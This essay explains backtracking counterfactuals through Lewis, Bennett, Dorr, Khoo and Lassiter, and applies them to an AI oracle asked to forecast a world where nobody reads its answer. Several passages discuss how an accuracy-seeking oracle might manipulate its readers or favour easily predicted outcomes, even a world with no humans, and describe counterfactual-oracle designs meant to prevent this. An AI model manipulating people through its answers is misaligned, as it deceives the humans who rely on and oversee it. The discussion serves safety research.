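# Counterfactuals that backtrack to the likeliest cause, and the strange worlds they can give an AI oracle

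## The question: what would happen if nobody read the answer?

A counterfactual is a conditional statement about what would happen, or would have happened, if something were the case. The "if" part is called the antecedent. People use counterfactuals to assign blame, learn from mistakes and plan, and they seldom stop to ask how the antecedent would have come about. For example, a commuter who wonders what would have happened if the 8.15 train had not run imagines a signal fault or a sick driver and concludes that the bus would have been full. The commuter has picked the most probable history that leads to a missing train, which is good enough for most purposes.

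Backtracking to the likeliest cause may fail in a case from AI safety research involving oracles, which are AI systems that act on the world only by answering questions. One proposal for keeping an oracle harmless is to have it predict a world in which nobody reads its answer. If the most probable reason for nobody reading it is a fire, the oracle may describe the world after a fire.

Suppose a finance ministry consults an oracle every quarter. On 1 March it asks what a national index of business investment will be in June, on a scale where 100 is an ordinary quarter, and it publishes the reply. Firms act on the forecast, which moves the index. They have some reason to trust it, because AI forecasters now rival the best human ones. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no statistically significant gap between ten professionals and the ten best bots on the forecasting site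 Metaculus, and de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that a bot was in first place in the site's summer cup that August. If the ministry publishes 110, firms that had been hesitating order their machines, and the index comes in at 110. If it publishes 90, they put the orders off, and the index comes in at 90. If nobody reads the forecast on an otherwise normal day, the index comes in at 100. But publishing 100 would give firms a little extra confidence and lift the index to 103, so 100 is accurate only if nobody reads it.

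### Self-confirming forecasts

The forecasts of 90 and 110 are self-confirming, which means that each still holds once people know it. Write Y for the index and p for the published forecast. Then p is self-confirming when

E[Y | the ministry publishes p] = p,

where E stands for the expected value. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, give the stock market as an example: a trusted oracle predicts a rise, people buy, and prices rise, though a predicted fall would have come true just as well. An oracle that aims only at accuracy has no reason to prefer either forecast, but it must give one, and the country gets more or less investment accordingly. Rubi and Johannes fear that predictability would settle the choice. A system that is after accuracy does best in a world that is easy to predict, and a world in which all humans are dead may be among the easiest.

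Social scientists argued about forecasts that affect their own outcomes long before anyone built an oracle. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the dispute to Oskar Morgenstern, who held in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied with fixed-point theorems. On a plot of the outcome against the published forecast, with both confined to the same range, a curve without jumps must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome agree. Perdomo proves that a forecaster who may randomise can find accurate forecasts efficiently even if the curve jumps. The paper also shows that this kind of accuracy can be of very little use, by constructing a case in which the forecasts are perfectly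 calibrated but explain none of the variance in the outcomes.

A self-confirming forecast may also be unrelated to how things stood beforehand. The blog post *Predicting perverse donors* imagines a donor who has written a cheque for £1,000,000 and, before handing it over, asks the recipient to predict the sum. The donor then rewrites the cheque for one pound less than the prediction, down to a floor of zero, so the only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor instead adds a pound, up to a ceiling of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. Both results would be the same whatever sum the donor had first written. The post concedes that few real donors behave like this, and that most forecasts probably affect events only a little. It is more concerned with forecasts that make people change course, such as a forecast of zero profit that leads the owner of a healthy company to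 close it.

This kind of accuracy is of little use to the ministry, which wants to know where investment is heading so that it can decide whether to step in. Neither 90 nor 110 will tell it that, so it may prefer to ask what the index would be if nobody read the forecast. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed, mainly for safety, an oracle that chooses its answer as if it expected nobody ever to read it. Such an oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because a few answers are hidden at random and it is rewarded only for those. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this design in a causal diagram, in which the actual state of the world has no influence on the oracle's reward. The unread forecast seems most useful for warnings. Someone who asks about coming dangers hopes that people will act on the forecast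 and so make it false, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out. An oracle that looks for the answer most likely to come true will tend to avoid forecasts that people would act to prevent.

A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it can be wrong once people do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this error in a toy experiment. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies and gave it feedback only in rounds where nobody saw the prediction. In the other rounds, the prediction influenced investors and customers, so a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company headed for a profit of 6, with a public prediction of 6, therefore made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The self-confirming prediction for that company would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero only in the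 rounds where nobody saw the prediction.

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that anyone who asks a question and reads the answer knows that the premise "nobody reads the answer" is false. When the outcome depends on what readers believe, the forecast therefore describes the wrong world. The objection is fair if 100 is treated as a prediction of the June index, because the index will not be 100 once the ministry has published the forecast. It has less force if the ministry wants a baseline, the state of affairs that its own announcements and policies would alter. Heitzig prefers to keep to the world in which people do read the answer and have the oracle report a set of values by a rule fixed in advance, so that it cannot choose among several self-confirming numbers.

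### Why did nobody read it?

Suppose the ministry does ask for the baseline, which is what the index would be in June if nobody had read the forecast. It hasn't said why nobody read it. The email may have gone to an unread folder, the website may have been down, the official who handles the forecasts may have been on holiday, or the press office may have held the forecast back because a minister was giving a speech that day. None of these would affect business investment much, so an oracle that assumed any of them would answer 100 or close to it.

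But the ministry, newspapers, banks and many firms read these forecasts every quarter, so a forgetful deputy may not be enough to keep this one from all of them. A fire in the building, sabotage of the oracle's computers, or a cyberattack that took down the country's networks might do it. So might a war, or an epidemic so severe that no one in the ministry cared about the forecast any more. Events like these can themselves depress investment, some of them enormously. An oracle that assumed one of them would forecast a slump that had nothing to do with whether people read forecasts.

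Other reasons are less dramatic but still awkward. The ministry might suppress a forecast because it was so bleak, in which case an unread forecast is a sign of a weak economy. Or readers might have given up on the oracle after a run of wrong answers. The most likely reason depends on the office and its habits. The harder it is for an ordinary slip to keep everyone from reading the answer, the more likely it is that an unread answer has an alarming explanation.

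### Learning and supposing

How much the reasons matter depends on what the oracle does with the antecedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates the choice with a pair of sentences from the philosopher Ernest Adams:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

The sentence with "didn't" is true because somebody assassinated Kennedy in 1963, so if it was not Oswald, it was someone else. The sentence with "hadn't" is, as far as anyone knows, false: Oswald acted alone, and nobody else would have killed Kennedy in his place. Linguists call the "didn't" sentence an indicative conditional and the "hadn't" sentence a subjunctive one. Someone who accepts the indicative treats the if-clause as news, so they keep what they know, including that Kennedy was killed, and revise their beliefs about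 who did it. Someone who considers the subjunctive imagines that events went differently and asks what would have followed, without assuming that Kennedy was still killed.

The ministry's case yields a similar pair. "If nobody read the forecast, something went badly wrong at the ministry" is a sensible inference for a person who hears the news in June. "If nobody had read the forecast, something would have gone badly wrong at the ministry" sounds odd, because leaving a forecast unread does not cause that kind of trouble. An oracle that treats the antecedent as news will still predict whatever has usually gone wrong when nobody reads a forecast.

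Grammar alone does not separate the two, though. A doctor can argue that Jones took arsenic by saying that if he had taken it, he would show just the symptoms he does show. The Stanford entry uses a sentence of this kind to show that a counterfactual can have a true antecedent. Similarly, nobody knows on 1 March whether anyone will read the forecast, so the oracle can merely suppose that nobody reads it, but it could also later learn that nobody did.

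### Three variables

A small causal graph makes the options precise. It has a variable C for the circumstances on publication day (a normal day, a forgetful deputy, a fire, a war), a variable R that is 1 if anyone reads the answer and 0 if it goes unread, and the index Y. Three arrows connect them:

C → R, C → Y, R → Y.

The circumstances affect whether anyone reads the forecast. They also affect investment directly, since a war closes factories whether or not anyone has read the forecast. Reading the forecast affects investment too, which was the ministry's original problem.

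A structural causal model turns the graph into equations, one for each variable, giving its value as a function of its causes and of background variables:

C = U_C
R = r(C, U_R)
Y = y(C, R, U_Y)

The U's are background variables, inputs that the model does not explain, such as the deputy's memory or the mood of investors. Each has its own probability distribution, and we assume that they are independent of one another. Their values determine everything else in the model. The antecedent "nobody reads the answer" is R = 0. The counterfactual world is the world, or the probability distribution over worlds, in which R = 0 holds, and there is more than one way to arrive at it.

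Evidential conditioning treats R = 0 as something learned. The oracle updates its beliefs about everything, causes included, and its forecast becomes

P(Y | R = 0) = Σ_c P(Y | R = 0, C = c) · P(C = c | R = 0).

An intervention, written do(R = 0), sets R to 0 by cutting it off from its usual causes. The equation for R drops out, the arrow from C to R goes with it, and the circumstances keep the probabilities they had before:

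P(Y | do(R = 0)) = Σ_c P(Y | R = 0, C = c) · P(C = c).

The sums differ only in their weights. A fire is very unlikely on an arbitrary day in March, but much more likely on a day when nobody reads the forecast. Conditioning uses the higher probability, and intervention uses the original one. If the circumstances affected the index only through R, both sums would give the same forecast.

Backtracking also reaches R = 0, by keeping all the equations in force and changing the circumstances or background variables upstream of R so that the equations lead to an unread forecast. Usually many changes would do this, so backtracking needs a rule for choosing among them, and the most probable one is an obvious choice. This is close to conditioning, except that conditioning averages over all the possible causes, including the forgetful deputy and the fire, while backtracking to the likeliest cause uses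 only one history.

An example from Judea Pearl, which the textbook section *Counterfactual Reasoning* works through, shows that the methods can give opposite answers. A captain may order two shooters to fire at a prisoner. Each shooter nearly always fires if ordered to and holds fire otherwise, and the prisoner dies if either fires. The second shooter fired, and the question is what would have happened if that shooter had not. The textbook infers from the shot that the captain probably gave the order, intervenes so that the second shooter holds fire, and then queries the altered model. The order still stands in that model, so the first shooter probably fired too and the prisoner is probably dead. Backtracking instead looks for the likeliest reason the second shooter would not fire. If disobedience is rarer than a captain who stays silent, the likeliest reason is that no order came. Then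 the first shooter probably did not fire either, and the prisoner probably lives.

The choice between evidence and intervention also arises for the content of an answer. An oracle that took its own forecast of 90 as evidence could conclude that it had grounds for pessimism, and so that the economy was weak. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by treating a deployed prediction as an intervention, which lets the system work out what would follow from publishing 90 or 110 without inferring anything about what led to the publication. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from LawZero, the organisation behind that design, has the system answer questions of the form "what if you were to output q?" but calls the accurate evaluation of such counterfactuals an open problem.

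For the ministry, an intervention yields a normal day in March on which nobody reads the forecast, for no reason. David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals also allows small unexplained breaks of this sort. Backtracking yields a day on which something caused the forecast to go unread. If the cause is a forgetful deputy, the oracle answers 100, as it would after an intervention on a normal day. If the cause is a war, the answer is far lower, and a ministry that does not know which day the oracle assumed may set its policy for a war that is not going to happen.

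## Why a counterfactual needs a history

Philosophers have long argued about how much of the past should change to make room for a counterfactual's antecedent. The most influential answer is "as little as possible". Lewis (1979) introduces it in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* with an example borrowed from P. B. Downing. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, it seems, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help so soon after a quarrel. So if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would be his usual generous self and would help.

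Lewis explains this by saying that counterfactuals are vague and that context settles what they mean. People ordinarily leave the past as it was, so Jim somehow swallows his pride and asks, and Jack turns him down. But a speaker can also work back from the request to what must have led up to it, in which case there was no quarrel. Lewis accepts this backtracking reading in special contexts, but he thinks people very easily return to the ordinary one. He also notes that backtracking tends to go with the phrase "would have to have been".

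Lewis treats the fixed past as standard because of how people reason. When they work out what would follow if today were different, they freely use what they know about yesterday, but not what they know about tomorrow. A man who thinks that acting differently now would avenge a wrong done to him last year does not ask whether the wrong would still have happened. Lewis also gives a practical reason, which he takes from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. If the past could vary without limit, nobody would know enough to tell which counterfactuals were true.

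### Small miracles

If the laws of nature are deterministic, two possible worlds (complete ways for things to go) that obey them are alike at all times or at none. A world that keeps our past exactly until this morning and then departs from it must therefore break one of our laws. Lewis accepts this and calls the breach a miracle, meaning only an event that violates the laws of the actual world. In Jim's case, the miracle is a few extra neurons firing in his brain, which leads him to ask for help.

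Lewis worked out how large a miracle to allow, and where, in reply to an objection from Kit Fine. On Lewis's theory, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the worlds most similar to ours in which its antecedent is true. Fine's example was "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust", which seems true if the button sets off an attack that nobody can stop. But a world where Nixon presses the button and the signal fails in the wire looks far more like ours than a world in ruins does, so Lewis's theory seems to make the sentence false.

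Lewis replied by comparing several worlds in which Nixon presses the button. In one, history matches ours until shortly beforehand, a few neurons misfire, and the missiles fly. In a world with no miracle at all, the entire past is different, however far back one looks. There is also Fine's world, where a further small miracle stops the signal. It never matches ours exactly again, because Nixon's fingerprints are on the button and the click is on his tape recorder. Finally, an enormous miracle could stop the signal and wipe out every trace, down to the light already on its way into space. Fine's sentence is true only if the world with the missiles counts as the closest, so Lewis chose an order of priorities that makes it so:

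1. Above all, avoid large miracles, which consist of many different breaches of law in many places.
2. Next, make the region of space and time that matches the actual world exactly as large as possible.
3. After that, avoid even small, local miracles.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters people care about.

This ranking does not mention past or future. Lewis derives the fixed past from it by adding that, in our world, leaving the actual course of history takes only a small miracle, while rejoining it takes a large one because every event leaves many traces. In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, Elga argues from the physics of irreversible processes that Lewis's analysis does not yield a fixed past in many ordinary cases. If Elga is right, people may still be entitled to hold the past fixed, but they need a different justification.

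### When the fork comes too late

The fork is the moment when the counterfactual history leaves the actual one, and the run-up is the stretch between the fork and the antecedent. Lewis saw that a run-up is necessary. Suppose a match lies a foot from the striking surface, and someone asks what would have happened if it had been struck at noon. If the fork were exactly at noon, the match would have to travel that foot in no time. Lewis therefore lets the last moments before the antecedent differ from the actual ones, and he hopes there is no very definite truth about how they would have differed.

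A counterfactual about an army needs a much longer run-up than one about a match, which needs only a second or so. Schwarz's *Unspecific antecedents* discusses an example of Bennett's that begins "If the German army had reached Moscow on 15 August 1941". On that morning the army was still far from the city. Schwarz supposes that the laws of nature are chancy, so that the antecedent can come true without a miracle, as an unlikely outcome of a chance process. In quantum mechanics, particles have a small chance of tunnelling, or appearing beyond a barrier that they lack the energy to cross. For a whole army the chance is absurdly small, but not zero. The latest way for the army to reach Moscow without breaking the laws of nature is therefore a quantum jump on the morning of the 15th.

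If the Germans got there that way, they would almost certainly have met little resistance, because Moscow had few defenders at the time. They would also have been baffled to find themselves there. People who wonder about a German arrival in August 1941 are instead thinking of an army that came by road after a faster advance, which the defenders would have seen coming. To get that history, the fork has to move back by at least several weeks.

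It is hard to say how long before the supposed event a counterfactual history should fork from the actual one. A late fork preserves more of the actual past, which people want to draw on in their reasoning, while an early fork allows a smoother run-up to the event. Bennett (1984), in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, describes the same tension within Lewis's theory. An earlier miracle can be smaller, but a later one leaves a longer stretch of matching history. With a fork in May 1941, Germany might have invaded before 22 June, when it actually did, whereas a fork in July keeps the invasion date but requires a faster march. The armies that met outside Moscow would differ between these two histories, so the choice of fork can change the answer.

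Lewis's ranking delays the fork until any further delay would take a large miracle, but it does not specify how many breaches of law make a miracle large. And in a chancy world the quantum jump breaks no law, so the ban on large miracles does not rule it out. One could also ban wildly improbable events, but then someone has to decide how improbable is too improbable, and how many weeks of matching history to give up for a smoother run-up. Schwarz thinks the analysis should balance lateness against smoothness but does not say how much weight each should get. He also remarks that theories built on chances or causal models look simple only after someone has picked the right chances or model, which takes careful judgement.

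A case of John Pollock's, which Bennett reports, counts against even the rule that the fork should come as late as a smooth run-up allows. A man left his coat in a cloakroom last night, and it was still there at noon today. A theft would have taken only a tiny change in the brain of somebody near the coat, no bigger last night than this morning, so both run-ups are smooth. But a theft this morning preserves a few more hours of actual history, so Lewis has to say that if the coat had been gone by noon, somebody would have taken it this morning. Bennett finds this plainly wrong, because a theft last night was just as possible and just as probable. If one attendant was on duty overnight and another in the morning, preferring late forks would mean blaming the morning attendant merely because of the hour.

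In a similar example from Schwarz, someone who usually runs either in the morning or in the early afternoon says, "If I had gone for a run today, I would feel less tired." The speaker means a run at either usual time, not one at 3 a.m. This suggests putting the fork at the start of the period the antecedent covers. But a run at 2 p.m., taken by itself, has a later fork than a run at 7 a.m. The speaker could then be right about 7 a.m. and about 2 p.m. but wrong about "7 a.m. or 2 p.m.", which is hard to believe. An alternative is to weight the possible routes by their probability, though this also has problems.

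### Histories without miracles

Bennett's own theory of 1984 does away with miracles. It considers only worlds in which the antecedent is true and our laws hold without exception, and picks out those closest to ours at the time the antecedent is about. One then runs the laws forwards and backwards from that time. A counterfactual is true if its consequent, whether about an earlier or a later time, holds in all of these closest worlds. What actually happened yesterday may be used as a premise only if it also happened in these worlds.

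Bennett says the quarrel example is no problem for this theory. He retells it with Mr Darcy and Elizabeth, and objects that Downing attends to her anger when reasoning forwards but to his pride when reasoning backwards. Changing which facts are held fixed partway through causes difficulties in either direction. In the world closest to ours today in which Darcy asks for a favour, he probably does not believe that they quarrelled, though she still does. Reasoning backwards from that world using its laws, we will find either that he has forgotten the quarrel or that she misremembers one. In both cases she is angry and refuses.

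The lapse of memory points to the theory's weakness. A world that closely resembles ours at one moment, apart from one striking difference, may have a very strange past. On the morning of 15 August the German soldiers remembered camping far from Moscow, and their maps and dispatches matched those memories. If the army had been in Moscow that morning but the memories, maps and dispatches were the same, no ordinary advance could have led to that situation. An ordinary advance would require changing those as well, and Bennett gives no rule for this because he leaves closeness at a time undefined. He later abandoned the theory. In a note added in 2011, he called it "certainly false" and referred readers to his 2003 book on conditionals for the reason, though he still stood by most of the paper.

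Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, also keeps the laws, but lets the past differ only microscopically until shortly before the antecedent. Dorr's case against miracles involves Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a true deterministic law. Nobody has put a glass of water on his lectern. Lewis's view implies that if somebody had, the law would have had an exception, and Frank's whole career would have rested on a mistake. This implication is bizarre. It would also give Frank a way to avoid regret, since after any foolish act he could tell himself that if he had acted otherwise, his life's work would have been wrong.

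Lewis doubted that a lawful world could stay close to ours for long before the antecedent, because small differences soon grow into large ones. Dorr answers that in our best deterministic theories, a world can stay as close to ours as we like for any finite time if its starting state is close enough. Because small differences grow, the lawful worlds that match ours very closely until someone spins a roulette wheel include, for each number, some in which the ball lands on it. So if a man had skipped breakfast this morning, yesterday need not have been noticeably different.

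Dorr still has to choose a fork. Fred tells Mary on the phone that if he were with her right now, he would give her a hug. The laws of nature allow the air molecules around Fred to move together by chance and sweep him to Mary's house, but he would arrive too bewildered to hug anyone. Dorr prefers an earlier fork and a more ordinary journey. Some antecedents need a fork much further back. For a big comet to have hit Washington yesterday, its path would have to have been different for weeks or perhaps years, and astronomers would probably have seen it coming. Dorr allows us either to accept that the city would have been evacuated, or to keep the Earth's recent history as it was and suppose that unlikely events hid the comet from every telescope.

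The most awkward objection to Dorr concerns bets. Gallow adapts it from Arif Ahmed in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*. A gambler is certain that the laws are deterministic and that the universe began in a particular state. Bet A pays $10 if it began in that state and nothing otherwise. Bet B pays $1 if it began in that state and $11 otherwise. She should obviously take A. But if she takes A, she expects $10, and on Dorr's view, if she had taken B, the universe would have begun differently and she would have won $11. If she takes B, she expects $1, and if she had taken A, she would have won nothing. In both cases B pays $1 more than A. Causal decision theory recommends the act that would bring about the best expected outcome, so it recommends B.

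Lewis's view faces the same problem with a bet on whether a miracle ever happens. Gallow avoids both problems by holding fixed both the laws and the beginning of the universe. This requires giving up a principle of logic that most theories accept, which is that if two things would have been the case, then so would anything that follows from them together. Others, including Dorr by Gallow's account, reply that we can't trust our judgement about such outlandish decisions. That seems fair for a bet on the exact initial state of the universe. Either way, the dispute doesn't help us decide how the German army got to Moscow, because it concerns changes to the past that nobody could observe.

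### Asking for an earlier fork

In *Backtracking counterfactuals, revisited*, Khoo tries to explain when people backtrack and when they do not. In one example, Smith stands on the roof of a twenty-storey building with only concrete below him, then walks back down the stairs. A friend says with relief, "If Smith had jumped, he would have died." Beth objects that Smith is rational, wanted to live and could see what was below him. She says that if he had jumped, there would already have been a net, so he would have lived.

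In Khoo's theory, a counterfactual is about histories that branch off from the actual one at a fork, and it is true if the consequent holds on all the relevant branches. Listeners assume that speakers mean to say something true. A later fork generally leaves fewer branches, which gives the sentence a better chance of being true, so listeners choose a late fork unless they have reason not to. By the time Smith might have jumped, it was already settled that there was no net, so Beth's remark about the net makes sense only with an earlier fork. When she adds that Smith would have lived, listeners take her to be talking about the same histories and keep the earlier fork. The order of her remarks matters, because her claim about the net would have sounded odd if she had first said that there was nothing below Smith.

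An experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues (2013), which Khoo cites, supports this account. Participants learned that A had caused both B and C, and that either B or C was enough to cause D. All four events had happened. Participants were asked whether D would have occurred without B, and answered on a scale from −1 (no) to 1 (yes). The average was 0.5 among people who got this question first, and 0 among those who had first considered whether A would have occurred without B. Thinking about the cause of B apparently led some of the second group to suppose that A hadn't happened, and so C and D hadn't either.

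"Might" conditionals are a problem for Khoo's explanation. A "might" conditional needs only one branch on which its consequent holds, so an earlier fork, with more branches, makes it more likely to be true. By Khoo's reasoning, people should therefore backtrack by default when they hear one. But suppose a man with only dimes in his pocket says that if he had looked there, he might have found a penny. This seems false, although a sufficiently early fork would allow a penny to get into the pocket. Khoo accepts the early fork but replies that the lack of pennies still stays fixed, because it is a salient fact that looking would not change. This reply handles the example, but it depends heavily on which facts are salient, and Khoo admits to having no general answer to that.

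Often nobody can work out what would have happened without some account of how the antecedent came about, and people assume one without saying so. Adlai Stevenson lost the American presidential election of November 1952 to Dwight Eisenhower. When someone says "If Stevenson had been President in February 1953", listeners assume that he won the election, though the speaker doesn't mention it. Bennett points out that if history had matched ours right up to February, Eisenhower would have taken office in January and Stevenson would have replaced him within weeks, which nobody imagines. When a finance ministry official asks about an unread forecast, they probably have an unopened email in mind. A colleague would guess that, but the oracle may have only the wording of the question to go on.

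## Letting probability choose how the antecedent comes about

When people have to fill in how an antecedent came about, they tend to choose something probable. Lassiter, in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, turns this habit into a rule. He starts from a remark of Albert Einstein's: "If I were not a physicist, I would probably be a musician." An intervention sets a variable to a definite value, but "not a physicist" doesn't specify a profession. Einstein might have been a barber, an electrician or out of work, so the antecedent doesn't determine which intervention to make. The word "probably" creates a second problem, because once we give Einstein a profession, he either is a musician or he isn't, so nothing is left uncertain.

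Philosophers call such antecedents unspecific. Lassiter proposes that we prefer the more likely ways of making them true, given what we know about causes and their tendencies. Einstein said that he lived his daydreams in music, so he would more likely have been a musician than a barber. On this abductive reading of the counterfactual, the antecedent comes about in the way that best explains it, which is usually the most probable way.

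### The two switches

Lassiter was responding to an experiment in Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion's *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals* (2018). Participants saw a diagram of a hallway with a light in the middle and a switch at each end. The light is on when both switches are in the same position and off otherwise. Both switches are currently up, so the light is on. Each participant judged one sentence about the diagram as true, false or indeterminate. To check that people were paying attention, the researchers also asked about a plainly false sentence, "If switch A and switch B were both down, the light would be off", and discarded the responses of anyone who got it wrong. They collected responses from 2,299 native speakers of American English and kept 1,425.

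| Antecedent | Consequent | True | False | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If switch A was down | light off | 66% | 2% | 32% |
| If switch B was down | light off | 65% | 3% | 32% |
| If switch A or switch B was down | light off | 69% | 4% | 27% |
| If switch A and switch B were not both up | light off | 22% | 37% | 41% |
| If switch A and switch B were not both up | light on | 22% | 32% | 47% |

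"A or B is down" and "A and B are not both up" are true in exactly the same situations. Most people agree. When shown a picture with both switches down, 81% accepted the "or" sentence and 91% accepted the "not both" sentence. But the two phrases led to very different answers when they were used as antecedents.

The results also count against the idea that a counterfactual is about the smallest change that makes its antecedent true. Suppose the light is off in the closest worlds where A is down, and also in the closest worlds where B is down. Any closest world where the switches are not both up is in one of these groups, so the light is off there too. Anyone who accepts the sentences about A and B separately should therefore accept that the light would be off if the switches were not both up, whatever they mean by "close". Most participants did not. The wording alone doesn't seem to have confused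 them, because 85% accepted the same sentence when the researchers changed the wiring so that the light was on only if both switches were up.

Ciardelli and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing the facts that an antecedent puts at stake from those it leaves in the background. If we suppose that A is down, B's position stays in the background, so B is still up and the light is off. If we suppose that the switches are not both up, both positions are at stake. Either switch might be down, or both might be, and if both are down the light is on. The counterfactual is true only if its consequent holds in all these cases. An "or" antecedent works differently, because it raises two suppositions, "A is down" and "B is down", and people check them one at a time.

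Another explanation is possible. Schwarz, in *Champollion, Ciardelli, and Zhang on de Morgan's law*, notes that a fifth of participants said the light would be on if the switches were not both up. They may have misread "not both up" as "both not up". Leaving out a similar share of those who judged the "would be off" sentence raises its acceptance from 22% to 28%, still far below 69%. Schwarz suggests that the wording also changes which worlds people treat as close. "A or B" draws attention to each switch separately, while "not both up" draws attention to their joint position, which makes it easier to imagine both down. It does sound strange to reject one sentence immediately after accepting the other, as one would expect if the standard of closeness shifts between them.

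### Lassiter's weights

Lassiter accepts much of this account but rejects the requirement that the consequent hold in every case. One of his counterexamples is "If it were raining or snowing in Washington, D.C., it would be raining." This sounds right, since snow is much rarer there than rain. But the requirement makes the sentence false, because snow would also make the antecedent true, and if it were snowing it would not be raining. Checking rain and snow separately does not help, because it yields the false sentence "If it were snowing, it would be raining."

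Another counterexample concerns a Rolling Stones concert with 90,000 fans. Someone there says that if not all of these people had shown up, the place would still be crowded. This is surely true, even though "not all" includes the cases where only three people come, or none. We ignore these cases because thousands of people would have had to decide independently to stay at home.

Lassiter's rule has three steps. The first is to prune the facts. We drop every fact that helps to make the antecedent false, and every fact that depends on one of those. We also forget what we had inferred about the background variables behind the dropped facts, and give these variables back their original probabilities. Call the remaining facts F*. Next, we list the candidate interventions, which are the different ways of setting the variables so that the antecedent is true. Finally, we give each candidate X a weight:

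W(X) = P(X | F*) / Σ_X′ P(X′ | F*),

where the sum runs over all the candidates, so that the weights add up to 1. The probability of the counterfactual is the total weight of the interventions that make its consequent true.

Pearl's firing squad provides a worked example, this time with a colonel who gave the order and riflemen A and B, who both fired. Would the prisoner still have died if A and B had not both fired? Suppose that the colonel was certain to give the order and that each rifle has a 1% chance of jamming, independently of the other. There are three candidates:

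- Only A fires: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099.
- Only B fires: 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099.
- Neither fires: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

These add up to 0.0199, and dividing each by that total gives weights of about 0.4975, 0.4975 and 0.005. The prisoner survives only if neither rifleman fires, so the counterfactual has a probability of 0.995. In Lassiter's own version, the rifles fail 10% of the time and the colonel has a 1% chance of not giving the order. The weights are then about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the probability is 0.9. If the colonel is soft-hearted and gives the order only half the time, the best explanation for why the riflemen didn't both fire is that no order came. The rule then gives a probability of about 0.15, although Lassiter's paper gives 0.28.

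The same method works for the other examples. If the chance of rain in Washington is 2% and the chance of snow is 0.1%, "it would be raining" has a probability of 0.02/0.021, or about 0.95. At the concert, if each fan had a 10% chance of staying at home, about 81,000 would still have come. Lassiter says the concert would stay fairly full even if each fan had a 90% chance of staying at home, but his formula leaves out the probability that the other fans do come. With that probability included, only about 9,000 would be there.

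We don't know how people set the switches in the hallway, so Lassiter gives each a 50% chance of being down. The three ways for the switches to be "not both up" are then equally likely, and the light is off in two of them. That makes the probability that the light would be off two thirds, which may be why so many participants answered "indeterminate". If so, their answers should change when they learn more about how the switches get into position, which Lassiter planned to test. If each switch slipped down only 1% of the time, the rule would give a probability of 0.995, as it does for the rifles.

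Lassiter looks back at causes only to weight the interventions. The colonel's possible silence makes it more probable that neither rifleman fires, but the intervention acts only on the riflemen. If the antecedent names a definite value, there is only one candidate intervention, which gets a weight of 1, so the rule gives the same result as an ordinary intervention. For example, if a model has a single yes-or-no variable for whether anyone reads the ministry's forecast, Lassiter's rule sets it to "no" without specifying a cause. It would compare the probabilities of a fire and a forgetful deputy only if the antecedent covered these as different ways for the forecast to go unread.

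### One route, all routes or every route

Lassiter's rule is one of three that are easy to confuse. Each starts from the routes to the antecedent, meaning the ways in which it could come about, but they use the routes differently:

- **Likeliest route only.** Find the most probable route and ask whether the consequent holds on it.
- **Mix of routes.** Weight every route by its probability and add up the weights of those on which the consequent holds. This is Lassiter's rule, with interventions as the routes.
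- **Every route.** Call the counterfactual true only if the consequent holds on all the routes, however improbable some of them are. This is how Ciardelli and colleagues treat "not both up".

The rules can give very different answers. Suppose the colonel, like the rifles, fails 1% of the time. The probability that he stays silent is 0.01. The probability that he gives the order and only A's rifle jams is 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.0098, and the same holds for B's. The probability that he gives the order and both rifles jam is about 0.0001. The likeliest route is now, narrowly, the colonel's silence, and on that route the prisoner lives. But the routes on which one rifleman fires make up about two thirds of the total probability, so under the mix the prisoner would probably have died.

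| Counterfactual | Likeliest route only | Mix of routes | Every route |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A and B had not both fired, the prisoner would have died (order certain). | True | 0.995 | Not true |
| The same, with a 1% chance that the colonel stays silent. | False | 0.66 | Not true |
| If the switches were not both up, the light would be off. | No verdict (three routes tie) | 0.67 | Not true |
| If it were raining or snowing in Washington, it would be raining. | True | 0.95 | Not true |

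Using only the likeliest route is simple, but the result can depend on how finely we divide the routes. Suppose the colonel might stay silent either out of mercy or because he is ill, with a probability of 0.005 for each. If we count these as separate routes, neither is the likeliest any more, and under this rule the prisoner now dies. The mix is unaffected, because the two probabilities still add up to 0.01. Requiring the consequent to hold on every route ignores probability altogether, so a single very unlikely route is enough to make almost any everyday counterfactual false.

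Causal models need a rule of this kind because, in their usual form, they do not cover antecedents like "if X had been 1 or 2". Pearl's *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* instead fills this gap with imaging, a method that moves probability from some possible worlds to others.

### Conditional chances

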